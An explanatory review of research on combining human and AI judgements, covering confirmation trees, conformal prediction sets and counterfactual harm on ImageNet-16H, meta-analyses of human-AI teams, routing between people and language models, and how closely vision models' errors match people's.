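The tree doesn't necessarily beat the AI alone, either. In 100 typical cases, the AI would be right in about 21 disagreements and wrong in about 13. At the pooled rates, the second person would choose correctly in about 15 of the first group and six of the second. That totals 21, the same number as always following the AI, so the two approaches would be about equally accurate. The rates come from separate statistical models and may not combine exactly, but they suggest that much of the tree's benefit is that a person approves every decision with little or no loss of accuracy.

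If all errors are independent, the tree beats the AI only when

(p_H/(1 − p_H))² > p_AI/(1 − p_AI).

The hybrid confirmation tree beats the AI alone if two people correctly outvote the AI more often than they wrongly outvote it. When people are right 70% of the time, the AI must be less than about 84% accurate for this to happen. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) show in *The hybrid confirmation tree* that the tree also beats a majority vote of three people if the AI is more accurate than the average person. With 70% accurate people, the tree therefore beats both the AI alone and the three-person vote when the AI's accuracy is between 70% and about 84%. This range can disappear when people's and the AI's decisions are strongly correlated.

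In six data sets, the tree was up to ten percentage points more accurate than a three-person majority vote and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. It could save work for a clinic that already asks several doctors about each case, but would add work for one that relies on a single doctor with AI advice.

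## Limiting a person's choice to a set of likely labels

People who see a model's answer can still reject it, and they often reject it when it is right. In another design, the model rules out unlikely labels and the person must choose from the rest. In a large experiment on ImageNet-16H images, people who had to choose from such a list were more accurate than people who could also choose a label outside it. Simulations suggest that better lists could improve accuracy a little more, but simulated people tend to do better than real ones. The list also sometimes leaves out the correct label, so some people who would have been right on their own get the image wrong.

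### Building a prediction set

The usual way to build a prediction set is **conformal prediction**. It uses images with known labels (calibration images) to find a threshold at which the set contains the true label with a chosen probability, 1 − α, called the set's coverage.

1. Score each calibration image as one minus the network's probability for its true label.
2. Sort the n scores from low to high. The threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
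3. For a new image, include every label for which one minus the network's probability is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose nine calibration images have scores of 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.92. If α is 0.2, the threshold is the score in position 10 × 0.8 = 8, which is 0.70, so the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.30. If α is 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.92 and the set includes labels with probabilities as low as 0.08.

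| Label | Model probability | Score | In the set at α = 0.2 | In the set at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | 0.48 | 0.52 | Yes | Yes |
| Dog | 0.33 | 0.67 | Yes | Yes |
| Cat | 0.15 | 0.85 | No | Yes |
| Bird | 0.04 | 0.96 | No | No |

If the new image comes from the same source as the nine others, the score of its true label is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten scores, so 80% of the time it is no higher than the eighth-lowest of the nine calibration scores. This guarantee holds even if the network is badly calibrated, but a poor network needs larger sets. The 80% is an average over images, so the sets may miss the true label more often for some classes than for others.

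A person who must choose from the set can be right only if the set contains the true label. Their accuracy is therefore the coverage multiplied by how often they pick the true label when it is there. The next table shows the trade-off between these two rates. The top row uses a network's accuracy at noise 110, the bottom row uses that of unaided people at the same noise level, and the middle rows are invented.

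| Labels in the set | Contains the true label | Person then picks it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the network's top label | 84.8% | 100% | 84.8% |
| A few | 96% | 92% | 88.3% |
| Many | 99% | 84% | 83.2% |
| All 16 | 100% | 76.0% | 76.0% |

If the set contains only one label, the network has already made the choice, and if it contains all 16, the person is choosing without the network's help. Any improvement over both the person alone and the network alone therefore has to come from sets of 2 to 15 labels.

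### The experiment with real people

The ImageNet16H-PS study tested the method on 2,751 people, who gave 194,407 answers about the photographs at noise 110. The label sets came from a VGG-19 fine-tuned for ten epochs, with 120 of the photographs used for calibration. The study collected answers for every set that conformal prediction could produce from this network, about 16 sets per photograph, to compare all values of α using real choices.

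People choosing from all 16 labels were right on 76.0% of images, and the network was right on 84.8%. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* plots people's accuracy with prediction sets but does not give the figure. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) cite the experiment as a case where people with sets outperformed both unaided people and the network. They found the same pattern in a wildfire-containment game in which an AI agent limited the moves available to 1,600 players. Players with this help scored about 30% better than those without it and over 2% better than the agent.

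The image experiment also had a lenient version, in which people could choose "Other" and then give a label outside the set. Accuracy was lower than in the strict version at every competitive value of α, even though the lenient version let people correct the network when the set left out the true label.

The researchers explain that, in the lenient version, people rarely chose the true label when the set had left it out. More often, the set contained the true label and people still got it wrong. This comparison doesn't fully explain the lenient version's lower overall accuracy, because some of those people must have picked a wrong label from within the set, which can happen in the strict version too. The lower accuracy suggests that people chose a label outside a set that contained the true one more often than they found a true label that the set had left out.

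### Finding the right threshold

The 120 calibration images give 120 possible thresholds, and testing each one separately on people would take many answers. The researchers reduced the number needed by assuming that a smaller set never makes a person's answer worse if it still contains the true label. If someone correctly picks "bear" from six labels, the program also counts a success for every smaller set that includes "bear" and a failure for every set that doesn't. If someone picks wrongly from a set containing "bear", it also counts a failure for every larger set. By testing the middle threshold first, the program can get a result for each of the 120 thresholds from about seven answers.

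Nobody can verify this assumption for an individual, because a person can't answer the same question for the first time under two conditions. The researchers confirmed that people were, on average, more accurate with smaller sets that contained the true label, except on easy images. They also broke this pattern by shuffling right and wrong answers among those sets. Even when they did this for every image, the threshold found by one version of the program gave accuracy only 3.8% below the best available.

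### Choosing sets for accuracy instead of coverage

Conformal prediction ignores which labels people confuse. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can produce poor sets even if the network's probabilities are perfect. Its example has three labels, say bear, dog and cat, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The person guesses at random when the animal is a bear. When it is a dog or a cat, the person is right 60% of the time and otherwise answers "bear".

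The person is right 49% of the time when choosing among all three labels. If the choice is limited to "dog" and "cat", the person is always right about dogs and cats and always wrong about bears, which raises accuracy to 60%. The best set therefore leaves out "bear", the most probable label. Conformal prediction cannot produce this set because it adds labels in order of probability, starting with the most probable.

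De Toni and colleagues estimate the accuracy of a set S as

g(S) = Σ m(j) × φ(j, j) / Σ φ(i, j),

where the outer sum runs over the labels j in S, and the sum in the denominator over the labels i in S. As in the 2021 rule, m(j) is a calibrated model probability and φ(i, j) is an entry in the person's confusion matrix. The fraction is the chance of picking the true label from the set, assuming that people keep the same relative preferences when some labels are unavailable.

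They prove that finding the best set is computationally hard in general, so they use a greedy algorithm:

1. Rank the labels by probability and consider only the top k.
2. Starting from an empty set, keep adding the label that gives the highest estimated accuracy, until all k are in.
3. Repeat for every k from one to the total number of labels, and use the best set found at any point.

The greedy algorithm considers every set that conformal prediction could choose, so its estimated accuracy is never lower than conformal prediction's. But it doesn't solve the bear example. The estimated accuracy of a one-label set is that label's probability, so the algorithm always starts with the network's top label, which it never removes. Such cases seem to be rare on ImageNet-16H, where the algorithm was as accurate as an exhaustive search.

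The next table shows the results at each noise level. Every answer made with a set comes from a simulated person, based on a confusion matrix of real people's unaided labels. The network is again VGG-19, and "conformal sets" shows results for the best of four conformal methods.

| Phase noise | Person alone | Network alone | Simulated person, conformal sets | Simulated person, greedy sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
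| 80 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| 95 | 85.9% | 89.5% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| 110 | 77.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| 125 | 60.3% | 79.2% | 86.0% | 87.4% |

The greedy algorithm's largest improvement over conformal prediction was 1.4 percentage points, at the highest noise level. The two methods had nearly the same coverage at that level (93.1% and 92.3%), so much of the gain probably comes from leaving out labels that people would confuse with the true one. In tests on artificial data, the greedy algorithm's sets were two to three times less likely to contain both the true label and the label people most often mistook for it.

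The test gave each method a different advantage. The greedy algorithm used the same model of human choice that generated the simulated answers, which would not happen with real people. For the conformal methods, the reported results use the value of α that did best on the test images.

The gains over the person and the network alone are much larger, but they are probably overestimated. When De Toni and colleagues compared their simulated person with the real answers in ImageNet16H-PS, the simulated accuracy followed the same trend as α changed but tended to be too high. One likely reason is that a confusion matrix averages over clear and unclear images, whereas real people probably do worst on the images with the largest label sets.

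The 2021 rule, which used real labels, gives a rough comparison. At noise 125, it reached 80.4% with a similar VGG-19, seven percentage points below the simulated person with greedy sets. Some of that difference could be real, because a person who sees a short list can look at the image again with those labels in mind.

### Selecting people for each image

Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, extend prediction sets to groups. Their program decides whose answers to use for each image:

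1. Everyone gives an initial label, choosing from all the classes.
2. The program builds a conformal set and drops anyone whose label is outside it.
3. For each label in the set, it uses people's confusion matrices to calculate how well the remaining answers support it, and takes the best-supported label as a provisional answer.
4. It keeps the people who would have more than a 50% chance of giving their initial label if the provisional answer were true.
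5. Those people choose again from the set, and the majority decides.

Suppose three of five people call an image "bear", one says "dog" and one says "oven", and the set contains only "bear" and "dog". The program drops the person who said "oven". If "bear" becomes the provisional answer, the program probably drops the person who said "dog" as well, because few people call a bear a dog. The method mostly removes people who disagree with the provisional answer. It doesn't save those people any time, since everyone has to label the image before the program can choose among them.

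Paat and Shen tested the method only in simulations, again using confusion matrices from real labels. On ImageNet-16H at noise 80, with sets averaging about 2.8 labels, it was more accurate than a majority vote of everyone or of a random subset, with people choosing from the same sets in each case. They give exact figures for CIFAR-10H, where five simulated people and the network DenseNet reached 98.5% accuracy. One person alone reached 95.2% and the network alone 96.3%, while combining one person's label with the network's probabilities using the 2021 rule gave 97.8%. The simulations assume that people's errors are independent, which probably overstates the group's accuracy.

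### Refining a set that people propose

The person can also propose a set first, which the model then changes. Noorani and colleagues' method is designed to keep the true label when the person included it and to add it when the person missed it. It makes the final set as small as possible while meeting targets for both.

They prove that the best solution uses two cut-offs on the labels' true probabilities, which the network's probabilities approximate in practice. The cut-off for keeping a label the person proposed is low, and the cut-off for adding a new label is usually higher. Suppose the cut-offs are 0.05 and 0.40, and a person proposes "dog" and "cat". If the network gives "bear" 0.55, "dog" 0.30 and "cat" 0.02, the program keeps "dog", removes "cat" and adds "bear". The program finds both cut-offs by conformal prediction, using calibration images where the person's set contained the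 true label for the first and images where it did not for the second.

The table shows coverage and average set size for ImageNet-16H with VGG-19. To make the comparison fair, the researchers adjusted the model-only method to have about the same coverage as the combination.

| Noise and proposed set | People's set | Combination | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95, one label | 92.6%, size 1.00 | 97.6%, size 1.43 | 97.6%, size 2.27 |
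| 95, two labels | 96.1%, size 2.00 | 98.3%, size 1.77 | 98.3%, size 2.10 |
| 125, one label | 72.5%, size 1.00 | 88.2%, size 1.36 | 88.3%, size 1.48 |
| 125, two labels | 80.1%, size 2.00 | 90.2%, size 1.49 | 90.7%, size 1.65 |

When people proposed two labels, the combined sets were smaller than people's own and had higher coverage, but when people proposed only one, raising coverage meant adding labels. The combined sets were also smaller than the model's own sets at about the same coverage, especially at noise 95, where people's proposals were better.

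The paper lists its target for missed labels at noise 125 as δ = 0.70, which by its own definition means recovering only 30% of them. But 0.70 seems to be the share recovered, not δ. With one proposed label, keeping 95% of the correct labels and recovering 30% of the missed ones would give a coverage of 0.725 × 0.95 + 0.275 × 0.30, or 77%. Recovering 70% gives 88%, which matches the result. The other rows fit the same reading.

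Noorani and colleagues built the human sets themselves, by pooling the labels that several participants gave to an image and keeping the one or two most common. The sets therefore reflect a small group's judgment rather than one person's. At noise 125, the group's top label was right on 72.5% of images, compared with about 60% for one participant. Coverage is also easier to achieve than accuracy, because someone still has to choose when the final set has more than one label.

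### When the set overrules a correct person

A prediction set can raise average accuracy while making some answers worse. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, define **counterfactual harm** as a case where someone is wrong with the set but would have been right alone. They again assume that a smaller set never hurts as long as it contains the true label. Under this assumption, harm occurs only when the set leaves out the true label and the person would have chosen that label alone, so researchers can estimate harm from labels people gave without help, before anyone uses the system.

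In the simulation by De Toni and colleagues, the best conformal sets at noise 110 left out the true label on 3.8% of images, so under this assumption they could spoil at most 3.8% of answers. Accuracy rose by 14.8 points, so the sets corrected at least four times as many answers as they spoiled. This trade-off may be acceptable for naming animals in photographs, but less so if the spoiled answers are a doctor's correct diagnoses of a dangerous disease.

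To control the harm, Straitouri and colleagues set a limit on how often it may occur. The program counts the harmful cases among n calibration answers and allows only thresholds for which

(harmful cases + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ limit.

With 500 answers and a limit of 1%, the method allows at most four harmful cases. The average rate of harm on new images stays within the limit if the assumption holds and the new images resemble the calibration images. Harm could still exceed the limit for some classes or groups of people.

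The researchers tested this with all five networks and simulated choices, and then with VGG-19 and the real choices in ImageNet16H-PS. Every threshold that removed any labels caused some harm. With simulated choices, the most accurate thresholds caused harm above the 1% limit, so staying within it would reduce accuracy. The trade-off was similar with real choices. In both cases, the estimates of harm depend on the assumption, because the data do not show what the same person would have answered without the set.

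A weaker assumption, that smaller sets help on average, is testable but gives a much looser upper bound. If a set raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it may have corrected 10% of answers and made none wrong, or corrected 20% and made 10% wrong. The upper bound therefore has to include every case in which the person would be wrong alone and the set contains the true label. At noise 110, people are wrong on about 23% of images. Keeping the bound below 5% would require sets that leave out the true label on at least 18% of images, which would defeat their purpose.

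The method of Noorani and colleagues limits harm more directly, by setting a limit on how often the program may remove a correct label that people proposed. At noise 125, when people propose one label, a limit of 5% means the program removes the correct label on about 3.6% of all images and adds it on about 19%.

Another option is to show people extra information only when it is likely to help. *Should I stay or should I show?* describes a program that estimates how often people would be wrong on each case with and without the information. The program shows the information if it would lower the error rate, say from 40% to 15%, and withholds it if it would raise the rate, say from 5% to 8%. In tests on benchmark data, this was more accurate than always or never showing the information. Mistaken estimates can still make the program less accurate than never showing it, though the loss has a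 proven limit. The estimates also describe an average person, so the program may show information that helps most people but misleads someone unusually good at the task.

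## Tests on other tasks and with newer AI systems

The gains on ImageNet-16H carry over to some other tasks, but not reliably. On average across many kinds of experiments, people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. People can still correctly answer 9% to 13% of the questions in recent tests that a language model gets wrong, but programs that try to pick out those questions have gained little or nothing. No published study appears to have tested a current vision model on ImageNet-16H. On other distorted images, the best models now match or beat the best people, so people have less to add.

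### The average over 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

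| Comparison | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people did better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI did better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

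People usually did better with AI than without it, but the combination usually did not beat the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Results varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task. The score the combination has to beat is also slightly too high, because the researchers use the higher of the two measured scores, and chance affects both.

These results do not contradict the gains on ImageNet-16H. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Most of the ImageNet-16H gains come from a formula that combines answers people and AI gave separately. When people did see a network's advice on similar noisy images, they outperformed the network only when it was less accurate than people working alone, which is consistent with the meta-analysis.

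Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. They cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. When classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. If people's and the AI's errors were independent, someone who always knew which to trust would have reached about 95% on the birds and 88% on the reviews. Both tasks left room to do better than either people or the AI alone, but the two together did so only on the birds.

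### Combining separate answers outside image classification

Combining separate answers on a different task is a better test of whether the ImageNet-16H results carry over. Yáñez and colleagues did this with BrainBench, which tests the ability to tell real neuroscience abstracts from altered ones. They found that a human expert was a better partner for a language model than another model was. This shows only half of complementarity against pairs, because the researchers did not test pairs of experts. They also chose conditions that favoured a human contribution. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* explains that they left out the strongest available models because a vastly superior partner might leave people nothing to add.

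*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* examines medical diagnosis, a more open-ended task. Physicians and language models each proposed diagnoses for more than 2,000 written case descriptions. Mixed groups were more accurate than individual physicians, single models, and groups of only physicians or only models. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, the study drew on over 40,000 diagnoses, and mixed groups did well because people and models made systematically different errors. This result is the closest match to the 2022 finding on ImageNet-16H, though written cases leave out much of what a doctor learns from seeing a patient.

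### Two tests with recent language models

Two studies from 2026 had less encouraging results. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions on general and specialist knowledge, long texts and detecting deception. More than 420 people and GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, answered them. The researchers left out one set of 300 questions that the model answered almost perfectly, used 40% of the rest to fit their methods, and tested the methods on the remaining 952.

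The model was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the majority vote of a few people was right on 49.9%. The best program for choosing between them reached 69.3%. That gain of 0.4 percentage points is about four of the 952 questions, far too few to distinguish from chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a program that always chose correctly would have added about nine points.

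Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found more room for improvement. Their 3,957 questions came from eight data sets, on subjects such as cultural knowledge, bias, lying by AI systems and unsafe plans for robots. The researchers took the most common answer of three people as the human answer and compared it with those of two language models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. For every 1,000 questions, the results with Sonnet were:

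| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 498 | 127 |
| People wrong | 155 | 220 |

**Perfect routing**, another name for the perfect rule, uses the right answer whenever either the people or the model gave it. Here it would be right on 498 + 127 + 155 = 780 questions, or 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. No real program can reach this figure, but it is the upper limit for any method that picks one of the two answers.

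The ceiling also includes lucky guesses. In one of the data sets, the task in each of the 800 questions is to say which of two replies someone preferred. A person who tossed a coin would be right on half of the questions that the model got wrong, and perfect routing would use every one of those correct answers. No real program could do that, so some of the 12.7 points cannot be achieved.

Shi and colleagues looked for questions that models get wrong. They required a model to score below 70% in a screening test, and rejected some data sets because it scored around 96% on them. The study therefore shows what people could add on tasks that are still hard for models, but it doesn't measure how common such tasks are.

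### Why the programs could not find the right questions

A routing program helps only if it gives people more questions that only they get right than questions that only the model gets right. Suppose the model's confidence is uninformative and the program gives people 200 of the 1,000 questions above. On average, those 200 include a fifth of each kind. The program gains 25 right answers and loses 31, so it does worse than the model alone. Giving people more questions increases the loss, so the best policy is to give them none.

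If the 200 questions selected for low confidence instead included 50 of the 127 and only 20 of the 155, the program would gain 30 right answers and reach 68.3%.

GPT-5-mini was close to the uninformative case. Its confidence was similar for right and wrong answers, and on the deception questions it distinguished them no better than chance. The odds were also worse than in the example. If the 8.9% applies to the test questions, the model alone was right on about 28%, so giving people a randomly chosen question was three times as likely to lose a right answer as to gain one. The programs used the model's answer on 93% to 99% of questions.

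Uninformative confidence cannot fully explain the other study's results. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.73, well above chance, and Gemini's had an AUC of 0.68. Yet across 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure and human–model pairing, the best routing rule for each was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the human and the model alone. Shi and colleagues picked those rules by their results on the test questions, so the average shortfall would probably be larger on new questions.

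Part of the difficulty is that the questions on which the model has low confidence are often hard for people too. People and Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of questions, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. A program has to find questions that are hard for the model but not for people, and the model's confidence is only an indirect sign of that. The program also applied one set of fitted rules to very different tasks, including two data sets that were not used in the fitting, whereas researchers working on ImageNet-16H fitted and tested their rules on the same kind of image.

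Unlike these programs, the 2021 rule could also choose the network's runner-up and account for which labels people confuse. People's confusions form a pattern on ImageNet-16H because "bear" means the same thing in every image. Unrelated multiple-choice questions have no such pattern to learn, since option B means something different in each one. The two studies therefore show that choosing between two answers by confidence is unreliable, but they are weaker evidence about how well a fuller combination would work where the labels stay the same.

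### What assistance did to people's answers

In both studies, researchers also tried to help people before they answered. Shi and colleagues showed some people three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, with reasons but no confidence scores. Others saw the question broken into smaller tasks, with Gemini's answers already filled in where its confidence was high. The table compares each group with people who had no help. The figures for questions the model got right and for perfect routing are derived from the published ones.

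| Help | Compared with | All questions | Model right | Model wrong | Perfect routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sonnet | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% | 78% |
| Three possible answers | Sonnet | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% | 72% |
| None | Gemini | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% | 77% |
| Smaller tasks | Gemini | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% | 71% |

People's overall accuracy barely changed, but their answers became more like the model's. They corrected far fewer of its mistakes, so the highest accuracy that could be reached by later combining their answers with the model's fell by about six points. When the model's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people rarely chose the right one. In one data set, when they picked from the list in such cases, they chose the right answer only 11% of the time.

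The researchers collected each condition separately and have no record of assigning people at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of the change. A drop of about 15 points with both kinds of help is still hard to dismiss.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues gave people help only on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. Showing them the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, which is behind by less than one of the 122 test questions. People improved by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. About two-thirds of the overall improvement therefore came from questions the model had answered correctly.

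Breaking questions into smaller tasks helped with looking up facts and understanding long stories, but not with detecting deception. The model tended to break down the topic of a conversation, such as gardening, and never checked whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

### Current vision models and distorted images

Research on ImageNet-16H has not kept up with vision models. Nalisnick and colleagues and Noorani and colleagues both used VGG-19, which dates from 2014. *PLACO* (2026) used a network that classified only 43.4% of the images correctly, and simulated people whose accuracy the researchers set.

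The nearest substitute, *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), used other distortions. It compared 58 vision models with 19 people in a laboratory, again using 16 broad classes. Ordinary blur and noise are now common in the web images that models learn from, so the researchers invented six unusual distortions, such as rebuilding pictures out of small tiles or covering them with stickers or geometric shapes.

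The best model was about as accurate as the best person on three of the distortions and far more accurate on the other three. People were still more accurate in some cases, such as on the strongest version of a distortion that breaks the picture into bent vertical lines. Most of the models had not trained on these distortions, unlike the fine-tuned networks in ImageNet-16H. When the researchers fine-tuned one large model on them, its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on the tiled pictures and from 51% to 94% on the vertical lines.

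A modern model fine-tuned on phase noise would therefore probably do much better than VGG-19, which classified about 78% of images correctly at noise 125. Anyone testing this should check which of the photographs the model was trained on, because Yáñez and colleagues describe the ImageNet-16H photographs as part of ImageNet's training set. If that is right, many models have been trained on the undistorted versions and could score higher on them than on new photographs.

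### Whether models' mistakes are becoming more human

A human partner can still help a more accurate model if the two tend to make mistakes on different images. Researchers often measure the overlap in mistakes with error consistency, which is 1 if two observers are wrong on exactly the same images and 0 if their mistakes overlap only as much as chance would predict. Li and colleagues found that newer models' error consistency with people ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models. They conclude that vision models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

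In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an earlier collection of distorted images that includes phase scrambling, a distortion much like phase noise. Models trained on both pictures and text made the most human-like mistakes overall, but no model was as similar to people as people were to each other. With heavy phase scrambling, the models trained on pictures and text were especially likely to choose the same wrong label as a person. Replacing VGG-19 with such a model might therefore make the AI's mistakes more like the person's. The study used versions of CLIP and BLIP that are several years old, so newer models of this type may differ.

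*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested 45 vision models on how they group separate visual elements into wholes. Thirty-four were more accurate than people, but only four of those were as consistent with people as people were with each other. The other 30 reached a median of 78% of that level. These tasks are quite different from naming objects, but again there is no sign that more accurate models must make the same mistakes as people.

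Whether people and a model do better together than two models also depends on how similar the models are to each other. Shi and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.41 between people and a language model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. With perfect routing, people paired with either model would have been right on 78% to 79% of the held-out questions, compared with 75% for the two models paired together. The pattern resembles the one on ImageNet-16H, although the human answer in this study was a vote of three people.

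### If the model is far more accurate than the person

Steyvers and colleagues' formulas show what a much stronger vision model would change. At noise 125, people are right on 60% of images, and the zone of complementarity ends when the network reaches about 83% accuracy. Suppose a new model is right on 95% of images. The table shows the accuracy of an ideal combination for three values of the latent correlation between the person and the model, with the correlation between two models held at 0.71.

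| Correlation between person and model | Person and model | Two models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.1% | 97.0% |
| 0.33, as estimated for ImageNet-16H | 95.8% | 97.0% |
| 0.56 | 95.0% | 97.0% |

With the correlation found on ImageNet-16H, the person and the model still achieve complementarity against individuals, but the gain over the model alone is less than one percentage point, and small errors in weighting the two could easily eliminate it. They don't achieve complementarity against pairs, because a second model of the same quality would add more than twice as much as the person does. At a correlation of 0.56, the person adds nothing.

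If the person's judgements were uncorrelated with the model's, however, the mixed pair would beat two models even though the person is wrong on 40% of images. Steyvers and colleagues suggest changing the objective that models are trained on so that their judgements depend less on the same things as people's. In this example, a model trained that way would gain more from a human partner than from another model like itself, if the training did not make it less accurate.
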